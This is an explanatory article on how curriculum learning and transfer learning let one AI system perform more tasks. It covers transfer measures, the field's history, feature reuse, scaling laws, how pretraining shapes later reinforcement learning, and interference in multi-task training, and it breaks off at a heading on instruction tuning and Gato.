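# How curriculum learning and transfer learning widen the range of tasks one AI system can perform

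## What curriculum learning and transfer learning are

Transfer learning and curriculum learning are related ways of training a machine-learning system. In transfer learning, a system reuses part of what it learned on one task to learn another. In curriculum learning, a system trains on material in a planned order, usually from easy to hard, so that the earlier material prepares it for the later. Researchers first developed both methods to speed up learning on a single difficult problem. Developers now also use them to train one system to perform many tasks.

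### Basic terms

A task is a kind of input with a way of scoring the output. For example, fixing a bug is a task if the fix is scored by running the program's tests. A domain is a family of related tasks, such as mathematics, coding or robot manipulation. Breadth is the range of distinct tasks that one system performs to a stated standard. The number of tasks depends heavily on that standard. A model might reach 60% accuracy on forty out of fifty tasks, but 95% on only six.

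Research on learning by trial and error defines a task more strictly. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Narvekar, Peng and colleagues, 2020) models a task as a set of possible states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward for each step. Changing any of the four makes a new task, so chess on a smaller board is a different task from standard chess.

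Transfer is the change in performance or learning speed on one task (the target) caused by training on another (the source). Measuring it requires a comparison, normally with a second learner that never trained on the source task. Transfer is negative when it worsens performance on the target task or slows learning. For example, a robot that has learned to grip bricks firmly may handle eggs worse than one with no prior training.

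A curriculum is a planned order, or a changing mixture, of training examples or tasks. The original formal definition comes from Bengio, Louradour and colleagues (2009), in *Curriculum Learning*. Let P(z) be the full mixture of examples that the learner should eventually master. At each stage t, every example z has a weight Wₜ(z) between 0 and 1, and the learner trains on the reweighted mixture

Qₜ(z) ∝ Wₜ(z) · P(z).

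The sequence of mixtures is a curriculum if no example's weight falls, the entropy of the mixture (a measure of its variety) rises from stage to stage, and every weight reaches 1 by the end, so that the last mixture is P itself. These conditions don't refer to difficulty. Bengio and colleagues left the task of identifying easy examples to the teacher, which is the rule, algorithm or model that selects what the learner trains on next.

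Later definitions are looser. Wang, Chen and Zhu (2020), in *A Survey on Curriculum Learning*, describe one that drops all three conditions and accepts any sequence of reweightings, including one that starts with the hardest examples. Narvekar and colleagues represent a curriculum as a graph whose arrows show what the learner must train on first, so one task can have several prerequisites. In practice, a plain list of tasks is the most common form.

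### Kinds of training

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training a language model. The model processes a vast body of text, predicting each next token, which is a word or a piece of one. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the true next tokens more probable. The stage can be so large because nobody has to label the text.

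Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies much the same procedure as pretraining to a far smaller set of example answers, which the model learns to imitate. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model learns from scores, called rewards, instead of example answers. It makes several attempts at each problem, and the algorithm adjusts it towards the attempts that scored well. Rewards are checkable when a program can do the scoring, for instance by comparing a final number with the known solution or by running submitted code against tests. "Base model" means the model before whichever later training stage is under discussion.

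Curricula are of interest largely because RL has no success to reinforce when every attempt at a problem fails. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand tries, sixteen attempts at it will all fail about 98% of the time. Most of the computation used on such a problem produces nothing, whereas an easier problem of the same sort would have given the algorithm some successes to reinforce.

Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled attempts is correct. If a model has a 5% chance of solving each problem in a set on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its pass@1 is 5% and its pass@64 is 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or about 96%. A model with a low pass@1 can therefore still solve many problems when given more attempts. Comparing pass@k at small and large k helps distinguish a model that has become more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve from one that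 has begun to solve new problems.

### Why a curriculum needs transfer

Narvekar and colleagues illustrate curricula with Quick Chess, a game for teaching chess to children. The first subgame uses only pawns on a five-by-five board, and the child learns how pawns move, capture and get promoted. The second adds the king, which the child must now keep alive. Further subgames add more pieces and larger boards until the child is playing full chess.

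The scheme works because pawns move the same way on both boards. If the small game had used different rules for pawns, the same easy-to-hard order would have been useless or harmful. Even with the same rules, some early lessons may not carry over. On a board without kings, a player has no reason to keep any pawns on their starting squares, and a player who gets used to advancing them all will have to unlearn that habit once kings are added. So an easy-to-hard curriculum can help only if what the learner acquires on the easy tasks transfers to the hard ones. Bengio and colleagues accordingly called curriculum learning a special form of transfer learning, in which the initial tasks guide the learner towards better performance on the final task.

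Narvekar and colleagues divide curriculum learning into generating intermediate tasks, sequencing them, and transferring knowledge from each task to the next. Ordinary transfer learning usually involves one transfer, from a source task to a target task, whereas a curriculum may involve a dozen, and a skill lost along the way can't help with later tasks. When all the examples come from one task and only their order changes, the learner needs no special transfer method but must still generalise from the easy examples to the hard ones.

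Curriculum learning depends on transfer, but transfer can happen without a curriculum. For example, a network trained on photographs of animals may help with medical scans even though nobody planned the first task as preparation for the second.

### Measuring transfer

The standard measures of transfer come from *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Taylor and Stone, 2009). They all compare two learning curves on the target task, one for a learner with earlier training and one for a learner starting from scratch. An invented example shows how the measures differ. Two identical robots learn to stack blocks, making ten attempts an hour. One starts from scratch, and the other has already spent 15 hours learning to lift single blocks. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeed.

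| Hours of stacking practice | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 0 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 80 |
| After 15 hours of lifting | 20 | 50 | 70 | 75 | 80 | 80 |

The head start, which Taylor and Stone call the jumpstart, is the 20-percentage-point difference between the robots before any practice on the target task. It doesn't measure how fast either robot learns afterwards.

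Final performance, or asymptotic performance, is the level at which each curve flattens out. Both robots are at 80% after 50 hours, so lifting practice seems to have brought no gain on this measure. But the first robot was still improving at the last reading and might overtake the second. Taylor and Stone warn that it can be hard to tell when a learner has finished learning.

Time to threshold is the amount of practice needed to reach a chosen level of performance. To reach 70% success, the first robot takes 40 hours and the second takes 20, a saving of 20 hours. At 80%, the saving is 10 hours. The saving therefore depends on the threshold, and the choice of threshold can be arbitrary.

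Total reward is the area under the curve. With one point for each successful stack, and straight lines between the readings, the first robot collects 200 points in 50 hours and the second collects 325. Taylor and Stone also define a transfer ratio, the extra area divided by the area without transfer, which here is 125/200, or 0.625. The ratio is sensitive to how reward is defined. If both robots earned an extra point for every attempt, successful or not, their totals would rise to 700 and 825 and the ratio would fall to about 0.18, with no change in their behavior.

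None of these figures includes the 15 hours of lifting. With them included, the second robot reaches 70% after 35 hours against the first robot's 40, saving five hours, but reaches 80% after 55 hours against 50, losing five. Designers should count the lifting hours if they set up that exercise only to speed up stacking, but have no reason to if they already own a robot that can lift. Narvekar and colleagues call the comparison strong transfer when it includes the source training and weak transfer when it leaves that training out because the time has already been spent. Most of the methods that Taylor and Stone surveyed relied on a person to pick the source task, yet the time spent on that task was still not counted. Designing a curriculum also takes effort, which Narvekar and colleagues found that researchers had usually ignored.

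Transfer can also be positive by one measure and negative by another. A third robot might start 20 points ahead but level off at 60%, which would be positive transfer measured by its head start and negative transfer measured by its final performance. Taylor and Stone recommend reporting several measures together. They add that none of them can be used to compare transfer between domains, because a 20-point gain in block stacking is not equivalent to a 20-point gain in chess.

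### A short history

Psychologists were studying transfer between tasks by 1901, and animal trainers have long used shaping, in which an animal learns gradually harder versions of a trick. Some early machine-learning work borrowed shaping. Wang and colleagues trace its use there to a proposal by Selfridge and colleagues for training a controller to balance a pole on a moving cart, starting with long, light poles and moving to shorter, heavier ones.

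For neural networks, the most direct form of transfer is to copy weights from one network into another. Pratt et al. (1991), in *Direct Transfer of Learned Information Among Neural Networks*, did this for two speech-recognition tasks, using weights from smaller networks trained on parts of the problem. Learning was up to ten times faster than with random starting weights. Pratt (1992), in *Discriminability-Based Transfer between Neural Networks*, added a step that estimates how useful the old weights will be on the new task and rescales them accordingly.

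Another line of work trained on several tasks at once. Caruana (1993) named this approach in *Multitask Learning*. In a longer paper with the same main title, Caruana (1997) observed that the standard method in the field was still to learn one task at a time. In one experiment from that paper, a network learned to steer from a simulated image of a road while also learning eight side tasks, such as locating the road's edges. Its steering error was about 16% lower than that of the best single-task network and 28% lower than the single-task average, although all the networks were trained on the same images.

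In *Is Learning The n-th Thing Any Easier Than Learning The First?* (1995), Thrun studied learners that face many tasks over a lifetime. He tested whether a program could tell a shoe from a pair of sunglasses after seeing one picture of each. Three standard methods classified about 60% of test pictures correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Three methods that also used pictures of five other objects got about 75% right. A fourth, which trained one network on all the objects together, managed only 62%, so having related data did not guarantee that a method would use it well. With 20 training examples, the leading methods scored 88% without transfer and 91% with it, so transfer helped most when data were scarce. That December, Pratt, Caruana and Thrun were among the organisers of a workshop called "Learning to Learn", according to Caruana's call for participation (1995).

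Meanwhile, researchers studied the order of training. In 1993 Jeffrey Elman argued that "starting small" was important, based on experiments in which a network learned a simple grammar. Douglas Rohde and David Plaut disputed the finding in 1999. The term "curriculum learning" dates from the 2009 paper by Bengio and colleagues, which reported gains on shape recognition and language modelling.

Throughout this period, developers usually built one model for one task. During the 2010s, computer-vision researchers routinely started with a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and adapted a copy of it to each new task. Around 2018, language researchers began doing the same with models pretrained on unlabelled text, the best known of which was Google's BERT. Each task still had its own adapted copy. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, often made these copies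 unnecessary. A user described the task in the prompt or gave a few examples of it, and the same weights could be used for translation, arithmetic and answering questions. Pretraining would be enormously expensive for any one of these tasks, but thousands of tasks now share the cost. Thrun had made much the same argument for lifelong learning, in which a developer can spread the cost of data over many tasks.

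### How developers train a language model in 2026

Developers differ in the details, often interleave the stages or repeat them, and seldom publish a full recipe. A typical sequence looks like this:

1. Pretraining on web pages, books, code and other text, with next-token prediction as the only task on the surface. Predicting text well involves many others, since the next token may complete a translation, a proof or a line of a program.
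2. A shorter continuation, often called mid-training, with the same prediction task and a different mixture: more mathematics, more code, longer documents and cleaner text.
3. Supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, worked solutions and records of software tools in use. Here the model learns to answer a question instead of merely continuing the text.
4. Training on preferences, in which people or other models judge which of two answers is better and the developer adjusts the model towards the preferred kind. Much of the training in refusing dangerous requests happens in this stage and in supervised fine-tuning.
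5. Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, on mathematics and programming problems and on longer jobs in which the model operates a computer over many steps.

Each stage starts from the weights the previous stage produced, so the sequence is a chain of transfers. The last stage depends on the earlier ones because a network with random weights would never produce a correct proof, and RL would then have no success to reinforce. Training in a later stage can also damage abilities learned in an earlier one. A large loss of this kind is called catastrophic forgetting, and because of it, training on another task does not always widen the range of tasks a system can perform.

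The sequence of stages in language-model training is a curriculum in the loose sense that the training mixture changes in a planned order. It is nearly the reverse of a curriculum as Bengio and colleagues defined it in 2009. Their definition required the mixture to grow more varied until it matched the final target, whereas language-model training starts with the most varied material available and then narrows. The order depends more on cost and supply than on difficulty, so cheap, plentiful text comes first and scarce, expensive examples and problems come later. Curricula in the older, easy-to-hard sense occur mostly within single stages, especially in reinforcement learning, where problems that are too hard provide no training signal.

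## How knowledge learned on one task is reused on another

The simplest way to reuse what a network has learned is still to copy its weights, as Pratt and colleagues did in 1991, and continue training on the new task. Developers usually replace the last layer, because its outputs correspond to the old task's answers. A network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories has 1,000 outputs, while one that reads chest X-rays may need only a dozen. Developers can keep the other layers fixed (frozen) or continue training them on the new task (fine-tuning). A language model can keep even its last layer, since its output on every task is the next token.

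Weights copied from a model trained on an earlier task contain features that the new task may be able to use. They also give training a better starting point, which can help even when the features are of little use. Large language models can also learn a new task from examples in the prompt, with no change to their weights.

### Reusing features

A feature is a pattern in the input that part of a network responds to. In image networks, the first layer almost always responds to edges and blobs of colour, whatever the task, while the last layer responds to the particular categories in the training data. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, measured where features change from general to specific. They split ImageNet's 1,000 categories at random into halves A and B, with about 645,000 pictures each, and trained an eight-layer network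 on each half. Then they copied the first few layers of the network trained on A, froze them, added layers with random weights on top and trained only the added layers on B.

A network trained only on B classified 62.5% of test pictures correctly. Replacing its first one or two layers with those of a network trained on A made almost no difference. Replacing the first three lowered accuracy slightly, and replacing the first four to seven lowered it further.

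Specialised features caused only part of the accuracy lost in transfer. As a control, Yosinski and colleagues froze the lower layers of network B and trained new upper layers on the same task. The frozen features suited the task, yet accuracy still fell when the network was split in the middle, especially after the fourth or fifth layer. Neighbouring layers had adapted to each other during the original training, and the new upper layers could not recover that match while the lower ones stayed frozen. This mismatch caused most of the transfer loss at layers three to five, and specialised features caused most of it at layers six and seven.

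Fine-tuning all the layers removed the loss in accuracy. Networks that started with layers from task A outperformed the network trained only on task B, by 1.6% on average and by 2.1% when they started with at least five of A's layers. Control networks trained on B for as long did not show this gain, so longer training did not explain it. Features transferred less well when A contained only man-made objects and B only natural ones, although features from a distant task could still be better than random weights.

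### A better starting point

Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, tested whether feature reuse explains all of the benefit of pretraining. They took networks pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned them on pictures cut into blocks and shuffled. When each block is a single pixel, the pictures contain no shapes, so features that detect edges or wheels are useless. On photographs and clip art, pretraining improved accuracy less as the blocks got smaller. But the pretrained networks still learned quickly at every block size, while networks with random starting weights slowed drastically. The shuffled pictures shared little with ordinary ones except their overall mix of pixel values, so much of the gain in speed did not come from recognising shapes.

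One possible explanation is that networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights stay in the same basin. If each setting of the weights is a point on a map and the network's error is the height of the ground, training moves downhill and a basin is a broad low area. Neyshabur and colleagues blended the weights of two trained networks in varying proportions and measured the error of each blend. The error stayed low between two networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights. It rose to a clear barrier between two networks trained from scratch, even when both had started from the same random weights. On clip art, the fine-tuned networks were 178 units apart on the map and those trained from scratch were 822 apart, but on chest X-rays the difference was much smaller (200 against 255).

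Pretraining therefore places the network in a basin, and fine-tuning moves it a fairly short distance within that basin. Copies of the network from earlier in pretraining worked just as well as the final one as starting points for fine-tuning, as long as they were already in the final basin. Liu, Long and colleagues (2019) also found, in *Towards Understanding the Transferability of Deep Representations*, that the error changes more smoothly around transferred weights, which makes training faster and steadier.

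Pretraining can give a model a better starting point even when the source data shares no subject matter with the target. *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025) reports that models pretrained on the output of random computations then learned from Wikipedia and Linux data faster than models starting from random weights. The comparison leaves out the pretraining on about 20 million synthetic examples, so it measures only weak transfer. *Towards Understanding Self-Pretraining for Sequence Classification* (2026) reports that pretraining on one dataset before fine-tuning on another could raise accuracy on both training examples and new ones, even in one-layer models. Better generalisation alone would not improve the fit to the training examples, so this result suggests that pretraining made optimisation easier.

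### Picking up a task from the prompt

GPT-3 and later models can often work out a task from a few examples in the prompt, such as three English words with their Welsh translations. Researchers call this in-context learning. Since no weights change, pretraining must have given the model a general way of working out tasks.

Small experiments suggest this ability depends on how many different tasks the model was trained on. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023) reports on small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Each prompt contained pairs of inputs and outputs generated by a hidden rule, and the model had to predict the output for one more input. Models trained on up to about 64 rules behaved as if no other rules existed, and they failed on new ones. Above roughly 2,900 rules, the models learned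 much as if they had trained on an unlimited number, and they could solve problems with new rules. Training for four times as long gave similar learning curves, so longer training did not make up for having too few rules.

*Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that a threshold also appears when the pretraining tasks are weighted toward some kinds of rule. The figure of 2,900 comes from one artificial problem and can't be applied to models trained on web text. *Transformers as Algorithms* (2023) notes that, however many different tasks a model trains on, transfer may fail on prompts longer than any it saw in training.

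### A higher ceiling or only faster learning

A pretrained network that scores higher than one trained from scratch may be able to reach a higher final score, or it may only be closer to the same final score. In *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training*, He, Girshick and Dollár (2018) distinguished these possibilities by training networks for much longer than usual. The main task was object detection, which means drawing a box around each object in a photograph and naming it. They used COCO, a collection with about 118,000 training photographs, and measured performance by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100.

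After 180,000 training steps, a network pretrained on ImageNet scored 40.3 and one trained from scratch scored 36.8. After 540,000 steps, the pretrained network scored 41.1 and the other scored 41.3. Earlier comparisons had used short schedules, so a difference in learning speed had looked like a difference in ability. The longer schedule was fair to the pretrained network because it had already processed 1.28 million ImageNet pictures about a hundred times each.

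Kaiming He and colleagues then trained both networks on fewer COCO photographs. They chose the training settings that suited the pretrained network and used the same settings for the network that had not been pretrained.

| COCO training photographs | Best score, pretrained | Best score, from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 118,000 | 41.1 | 41.3 |
| 35,000 | 36.3 | 36.3 |
| 10,000 | 26.0 | 25.9 |
| 3,500 | 16.0 | 9.3 |
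| 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.5 |

Training from scratch caught up with pretraining when there were 10,000 training photographs, but not when there were 3,500. With 1,000, the network trained from scratch eventually learned its training pictures as well as the pretrained one did, so further training could not help, but it did much worse on new pictures. Tuning its settings raised its score only to 5.4. On PASCAL VOC, another detection dataset, training from scratch levelled off at 77.6, against 82.7 with pretraining, although it ran for eight times as many steps. That dataset has about 15,000 training images, but they average 2.3 objects each instead of COCO's seven, and cover 20 categories instead of 80.

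Pretraining mainly saves training time when the target task has plenty of data, but it raises the attainable score when data are scarce. The source data then provide information that the target data lack and that more training on the same few examples can't supply.

Yosinski and colleagues found a lasting gain from pretraining with 645,000 target pictures, which seems to conflict with the results of Kaiming He and colleagues. A likely reason is that Yosinski's source and target tasks were nearly the same, so the source pictures were almost extra target data. Kaiming He's team moved from naming the subject of a picture to locating objects within it, and pretraining did not improve fine localisation. On a stricter score that counts a box only if it closely overlaps the object, the networks trained from scratch scored 0.8 and 1.0 points higher.

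Recent work in other sciences has found gains from pretraining that longer training from scratch did not erase. In *Pretraining and Distillation Matter More Than Architecture Family for Label-Free Single-Cell Classification* (2026), a pretrained network classified 91.35% of cells correctly. The same network trained from scratch on a longer schedule reached 87.99%, less than the 90.00% of a much smaller pretrained network. *Pre-Training for Simulation-Based Science* (2026) studied jets, the sprays of particles produced in high-energy collisions. Models pretrained to generate jets were better after 100 passes through the data than models trained from scratch ever became. But the models trained from scratch were still improving with longer training, so they might have scored higher with more.

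*Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026) compared language models trained on a set of Go data either once or twice before reinforcement learning on the game. The model trained on the data twice started out stronger but ended up weaker than the model trained on it once. This is a single comparison on one game, but it shows the risk of choosing a starting model by its initial score.

### A scaling law for transfer

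Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, expressed the value of pretraining as an amount of data. They took language models pretrained on English text and fine-tuned them on Python code. For each one they asked how much more Python a model of the same size, trained only on Python, would have needed to predict code equally well. They called this amount the effective data transferred and found that it follows

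D_T = k · D_F^α · N^β

where

- D_T is the effective data transferred, in characters of Python;
- D_F is the amount of Python used for fine-tuning, also in characters;
- N is the number of weights in the model, leaving out those that encode vocabulary and position;
- k, α and β are constants fitted to the experiments. For text to Python, k = 19,000, α = 0.18 and β = 0.38.

For a model with 40 million weights and 300,000 characters of Python, about the length of a short novel, D_F^α is about 9.7 and N^β is about 774. D_T is therefore 19,000 × 9.7 × 774, or roughly 142 million characters, so pretraining on English was worth about 475 times as much Python as the developer had. Hernandez and colleagues' graph puts the ratio for this case nearer 1,000, so the fitted formula can be off by a factor of about two.

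With ten times as much Python, D_T grows only by a factor of 10^0.18, or about 1.5, so the ratio of D_T to D_F falls from 475 to about 72. Making the model ten times larger, with the same pretraining, multiplies D_T by 2.4. Models trained from scratch on a small fixed dataset stopped improving as they got larger, but pretrained ones kept improving. This agrees with the image results, in which pretraining raised the attainable score when data were scarce.

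The constants depend on the source data. When half the pretraining data was code in other programming languages, k rose to 210,000 and α fell to 0.096, while β stayed the same. In the example above, D_T becomes about 545 million characters, nearly four times the earlier figure. Hernandez and colleagues interpret a smaller α as a sign that the source is closer to the target. They also checked whether stray Python in the English text could explain the results, and concluded that it accounted for less than half of the effect.

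The formula applies only when data are scarce. Hernandez and colleagues put the limit at a tenth of the data that a model of the given size would need to get within 1% of its best possible performance. Close to that full amount, pretraining hurt their smallest models, which did better when trained from scratch. Even 10 or 100 times the full amount of Python did not close the gap. They called this ossification, because pretraining seemed to have left the weights unable to adapt well to the new data. The formula can't represent such harm, since it always gives a positive D_T. It is unclear how far the harm extends, because they had not tuned the training settings for fine-tuning and larger models may behave differently.

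*An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) prefers a law that includes the amount of pretraining:

L = (G + A · p^(−a)) · f^(−b) + E

Here L is the model's error on the target task, p is the amount of pretraining data, f is the number of fine-tuning examples, and E is the error that no amount of data removes. The remaining letters are fitted constants. More pretraining shrinks the term with A towards zero but doesn't change G, and only more fine-tuning examples can reduce the error that G contributes. So when a source has a large G, additional pretraining stops helping early.

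Too much pretraining may also make a model worse at learning new tasks. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) documents this in several language models of different sizes and calls it catastrophic overtraining. According to its theoretical analysis, the damage is worst when the pretraining and fine-tuning tasks are poorly matched.

### Why diverse source tasks help

Scaling laws describe how much transfer occurs between two given bodies of data. A separate line of theory explains why many different source tasks are better than one. It begins with *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2011), first published in a journal in 2000. Baxter imagined a learner facing many related tasks, such as recognising different handwritten characters. Straightening and centring the image helps with every character, so a learner that discovers this step on some characters has an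 advantage on the rest. In one experiment, Baxter and a colleague trained a measure of similarity on 400 Japanese characters, then used it unchanged to learn 2,600 others.

Baxter proved that *n* tasks learned together need on the order of *a* + *b*/*n* examples each. Here *a* is roughly the number of examples a task needs when the right features are already known, and *b* measures how many possible sets of features the learner has to choose from. If *a* is 100 and *b* is 10,000, a task learned alone needs about 10,100 examples, while each of 100 tasks learned together needs about 200. The proof leaves out constant factors, so only the proportions matter. He also proved that features learned on enough tasks will probably suit new tasks of the same kind, and that the number of tasks required grows in proportion to *b*.

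Baxter assumed that new tasks come from the same source as the old ones. Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, replaced this assumption with a condition on how varied the training tasks are. In their model, all tasks share a representation, which turns the raw input into a short list of features, and each task adds a simple rule of its own on top. The learner first works out the representation from t training tasks with n examples each. It then keeps the representation fixed and learns a rule for the new task from m examples. Leaving out constants and logarithms, its error on the new task, beyond the smallest error possible, is at most about

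(1/ν) · √[(C(H) + t · C(F)) / (n · t)] + √[C(F) / m]

C(H) is the complexity of the shared representation, roughly how much there is to learn about it, and C(F) is the complexity of one task's rule. The first term is the error from an imperfect representation, which shrinks as examples accumulate across all the training tasks. The second is the error from learning the new task's rule, which does not depend on C(H). With enough training data, the learner therefore needs new examples only to learn that simple rule. If 10,000 raw inputs can be reduced to 10 features and the rules are linear, it needs about a thousandth as many examples as a learner starting from scratch.

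The remaining symbol, ν (nu), stands for the diversity of the training tasks. For example, a representation of a house should summarise its size and its state of repair. If every training task depends only on size, such as predicting floor area, heating costs and the number of rooms, a representation that replaces the state of repair with a meaningless number will do perfectly well on all of them, but it will fail on a new task such as predicting the cost of repairs. Adding a hundred more tasks about size won't help, but adding one that depends on the state of repair might.

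When the rules are linear, each task is a vector of the weights it gives to the features. The tasks are diverse when these vectors together span the feature space. If they barely extend in one direction, ν is small and the first term of the bound is large.

The guarantee requires strong assumptions. All tasks must have the same kind of inputs, and the true representation must be among those the learner can express. Tripuraneni and colleagues prove the guarantee only for frozen representations and leave fine-tuning to later work. They can calculate ν for linear rules, but their definition gives no practical way to calculate it for a body of web text. For language models, the theory is better at explaining why a gap in the pretraining data can matter than at predicting how much.

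### How pretraining data limit later training

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how far pretraining determines what a language model can gain from reinforcement learning (RL). They used chess, where they could control all the data. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion weights on human games, fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning written in chess moves, and then trained them with RL on puzzles. A model earned a reward only if it played every move of the solution.

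The chess models' error in predicting human moves, measured before any puzzle training, was a good predictor of their puzzle scores after a given amount of RL. Models with longer pretraining also improved faster during RL. The same pattern appeared in a language model with 1 billion weights pretrained on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mathematical text. Most runs ended before progress levelled off, so they don't directly show how high the scores could go. Pass@16, the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts, gives an indirect indication. In the larger chess models, RL hardly changed this share, and more pretraining often raised it further than the same amount of computation spent on RL. On hard puzzles, though, RL also led the models to play correct moves they had almost never played before.

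The content of the pretraining data matters as well as the amount. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that RL on school mathematics can work early in pretraining, and that its success depended more on the mixture of pretraining data than on the size of the model. The models had 1 and 4 billion weights, far fewer than the largest current systems. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) describes a more controlled test, which kept the RL problems at 11 to 14 operations each and varied the share of pretraining problems with 7 to 10 operations. It concludes that RL can extend skills the model learned in pretraining, but that the model may lack the skills RL needs to extend if its pretraining included only easy problems.

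The base model also influences which problems RL will solve. According to *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026), independent RL runs from the same base model tend to improve on the same problems, and which problems those are changes with the base model.

*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) analyses a simplified theoretical setting in which a share p of the pretraining examples include worked solutions and the rest give only answers. If p is below a third, the number of RL rounds needed for perfect accuracy grows at most in proportion to log((1 − p)/p). Cutting the share from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 only about doubles this bound, though it grows without limit as p approaches zero. In this setting, rarer worked solutions can mean longer training, but RL can still teach the skill unless pretraining includes none at all.

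Some effects of pretraining data appear only after further fine-tuning. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes models trained on some music data during pretraining and the rest afterwards. Moving more of a fixed amount of music data into pretraining made the models slightly worse at music at first, but they kept more of their ability in music after further fine-tuning on chemistry data. A developer who tested the models only before the chemistry training would have chosen a mixture that preserved less of that ability.

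## Training one model on many tasks at once

A developer who trains a model on one task after another risks damaging the earlier skills. The alternative is joint training, in which the training data mixes examples from all the tasks and one network learns them together, as Caruana's steering network did with its eight side tasks. The training algorithm then minimises a weighted sum of the errors, or losses:

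L(θ) = w₁ · L₁(θ) + w₂ · L₂(θ) + … + wₙ · Lₙ(θ)

Here θ stands for the network's weights (its parameters), Lᵢ is the loss on task i, and wᵢ is that task's mixture weight. Developers usually apply the mixture weights through sampling, so a task with a mixture weight of 0.2 supplies 20% of the training examples.

Choosing how much to sample from each task is hardest when the tasks have very different amounts of data. If a developer has 1,000 times as much English text as Swahili, sampling in proportion to supply gives the model almost no Swahili. A common compromise is to raise each language's share of the data to a power below 1 and sample in proportion to the results. With a power of 0.3, the ratio falls from 1,000:1 to about 8:1. However, the model then trains on the same Swahili pages repeatedly and gains less from them each time.

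### When one task helps another

The gradient of a loss is a list with one number per parameter, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. To reduce the loss on task A, the algorithm subtracts a small multiple η of A's gradient, g_A, from the parameters. This step also changes the loss on task B. For a small enough step, the change is each parameter's movement times B's gradient for that parameter, added up over all the parameters:

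ΔL_B ≈ g_B · (−η g_A) = −η (g_A · g_B)

When the dot product g_A · g_B is positive, the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, and training on A also reduces the loss on B. When the dot product is negative, training on A increases the loss on B, an effect researchers call gradient interference.

Suppose the network has two parameters, with g_A = (1, 2) and η = 0.1. If g_B = (2, −0.5), the dot product is 1 × 2 + 2 × (−0.5) = 1, so B's loss falls by 0.1. The tasks need opposite changes to the second parameter, but the change to the first lowers B's loss more than the change to the second raises it. If g_B = (1, −1), the dot product is 1 − 2 = −1, and B's loss rises by 0.1.

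In joint training, B's own examples can offset this harm. The table shows how each loss changes in the second case after one step with different mixture weights.

| Weight on A | Weight on B | Change in A's loss | Change in B's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.50 | +0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.38 | +0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.20 | −0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.02 | −0.14 |
| 0 | 1 | +0.10 | −0.20 |

Both losses fall as long as A's weight is between one sixth and two thirds. Conflicting gradients can therefore slow joint training without making the model worse at either task, and the mixture weights determine which task's progress slows more.

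The formula describes a single small training step. Over thousands of steps the gradients change, so tasks that conflict early may stop conflicting later, or the reverse. Under the formula, A also affects B as much as B affects A, but transfer over a whole training run is often unequal.

### Remedies for interference

The simplest remedy is to change the mixture weights, either by trying several settings or by using a rule that adjusts them during training. A more elaborate remedy is to change the gradients. When two gradients have a negative dot product, PCGrad, which Tianhe Yu and colleagues introduced in 2020, removes from each the part that points against the other. In the conflicting example, g_A becomes (1.5, 1.5), which has a dot product of zero with the original g_B, and g_B becomes (1.2, −0.6). A step along their average, (1.35, 0.45), lowers A's loss by 0.225 and B's by 0.09. Both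 reductions are larger than those for equal weights in the table.

But (1.35, 0.45) also equals 0.6 g_A + 0.75 g_B. An ordinary step with mixture weights of about 0.44 and 0.56, and a step size 35% larger, would have had the same effect. With two tasks, this kind of projection is always equivalent to changing the mixture weights and the step size, by amounts that can vary from step to step.

Elaborate methods for multi-task training often fail to beat simple ones. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) compared specialised multi-task algorithms with a plain sum of the task losses. With the usual techniques for stabilising training and preventing overfitting, the plain sum matched or beat the specialised algorithms in popular supervised and reinforcement learning tests. Most of those algorithms also need a separate gradient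 for every task, which takes extra memory and time. Derrick Xin and colleagues at Google reported the same year that such methods gave no improvement over well-chosen fixed weights on the task losses. Finding good weights still takes a lot of computation when there are dozens of tasks, because each trial is a training run.

Using a larger model is another remedy, since it gives tasks more room to use different parameters. A developer can also give each task some parameters of its own. *Domain-Routed Delta Optimization for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a model with separate components for mathematics, code and following instructions. All three help produce every answer, but examples from each domain update only that domain's component. This stops one domain's updates from overwriting another's component, but it also stops a component from learning directly from the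 other domains' examples.

### Instruction tuning and Gato

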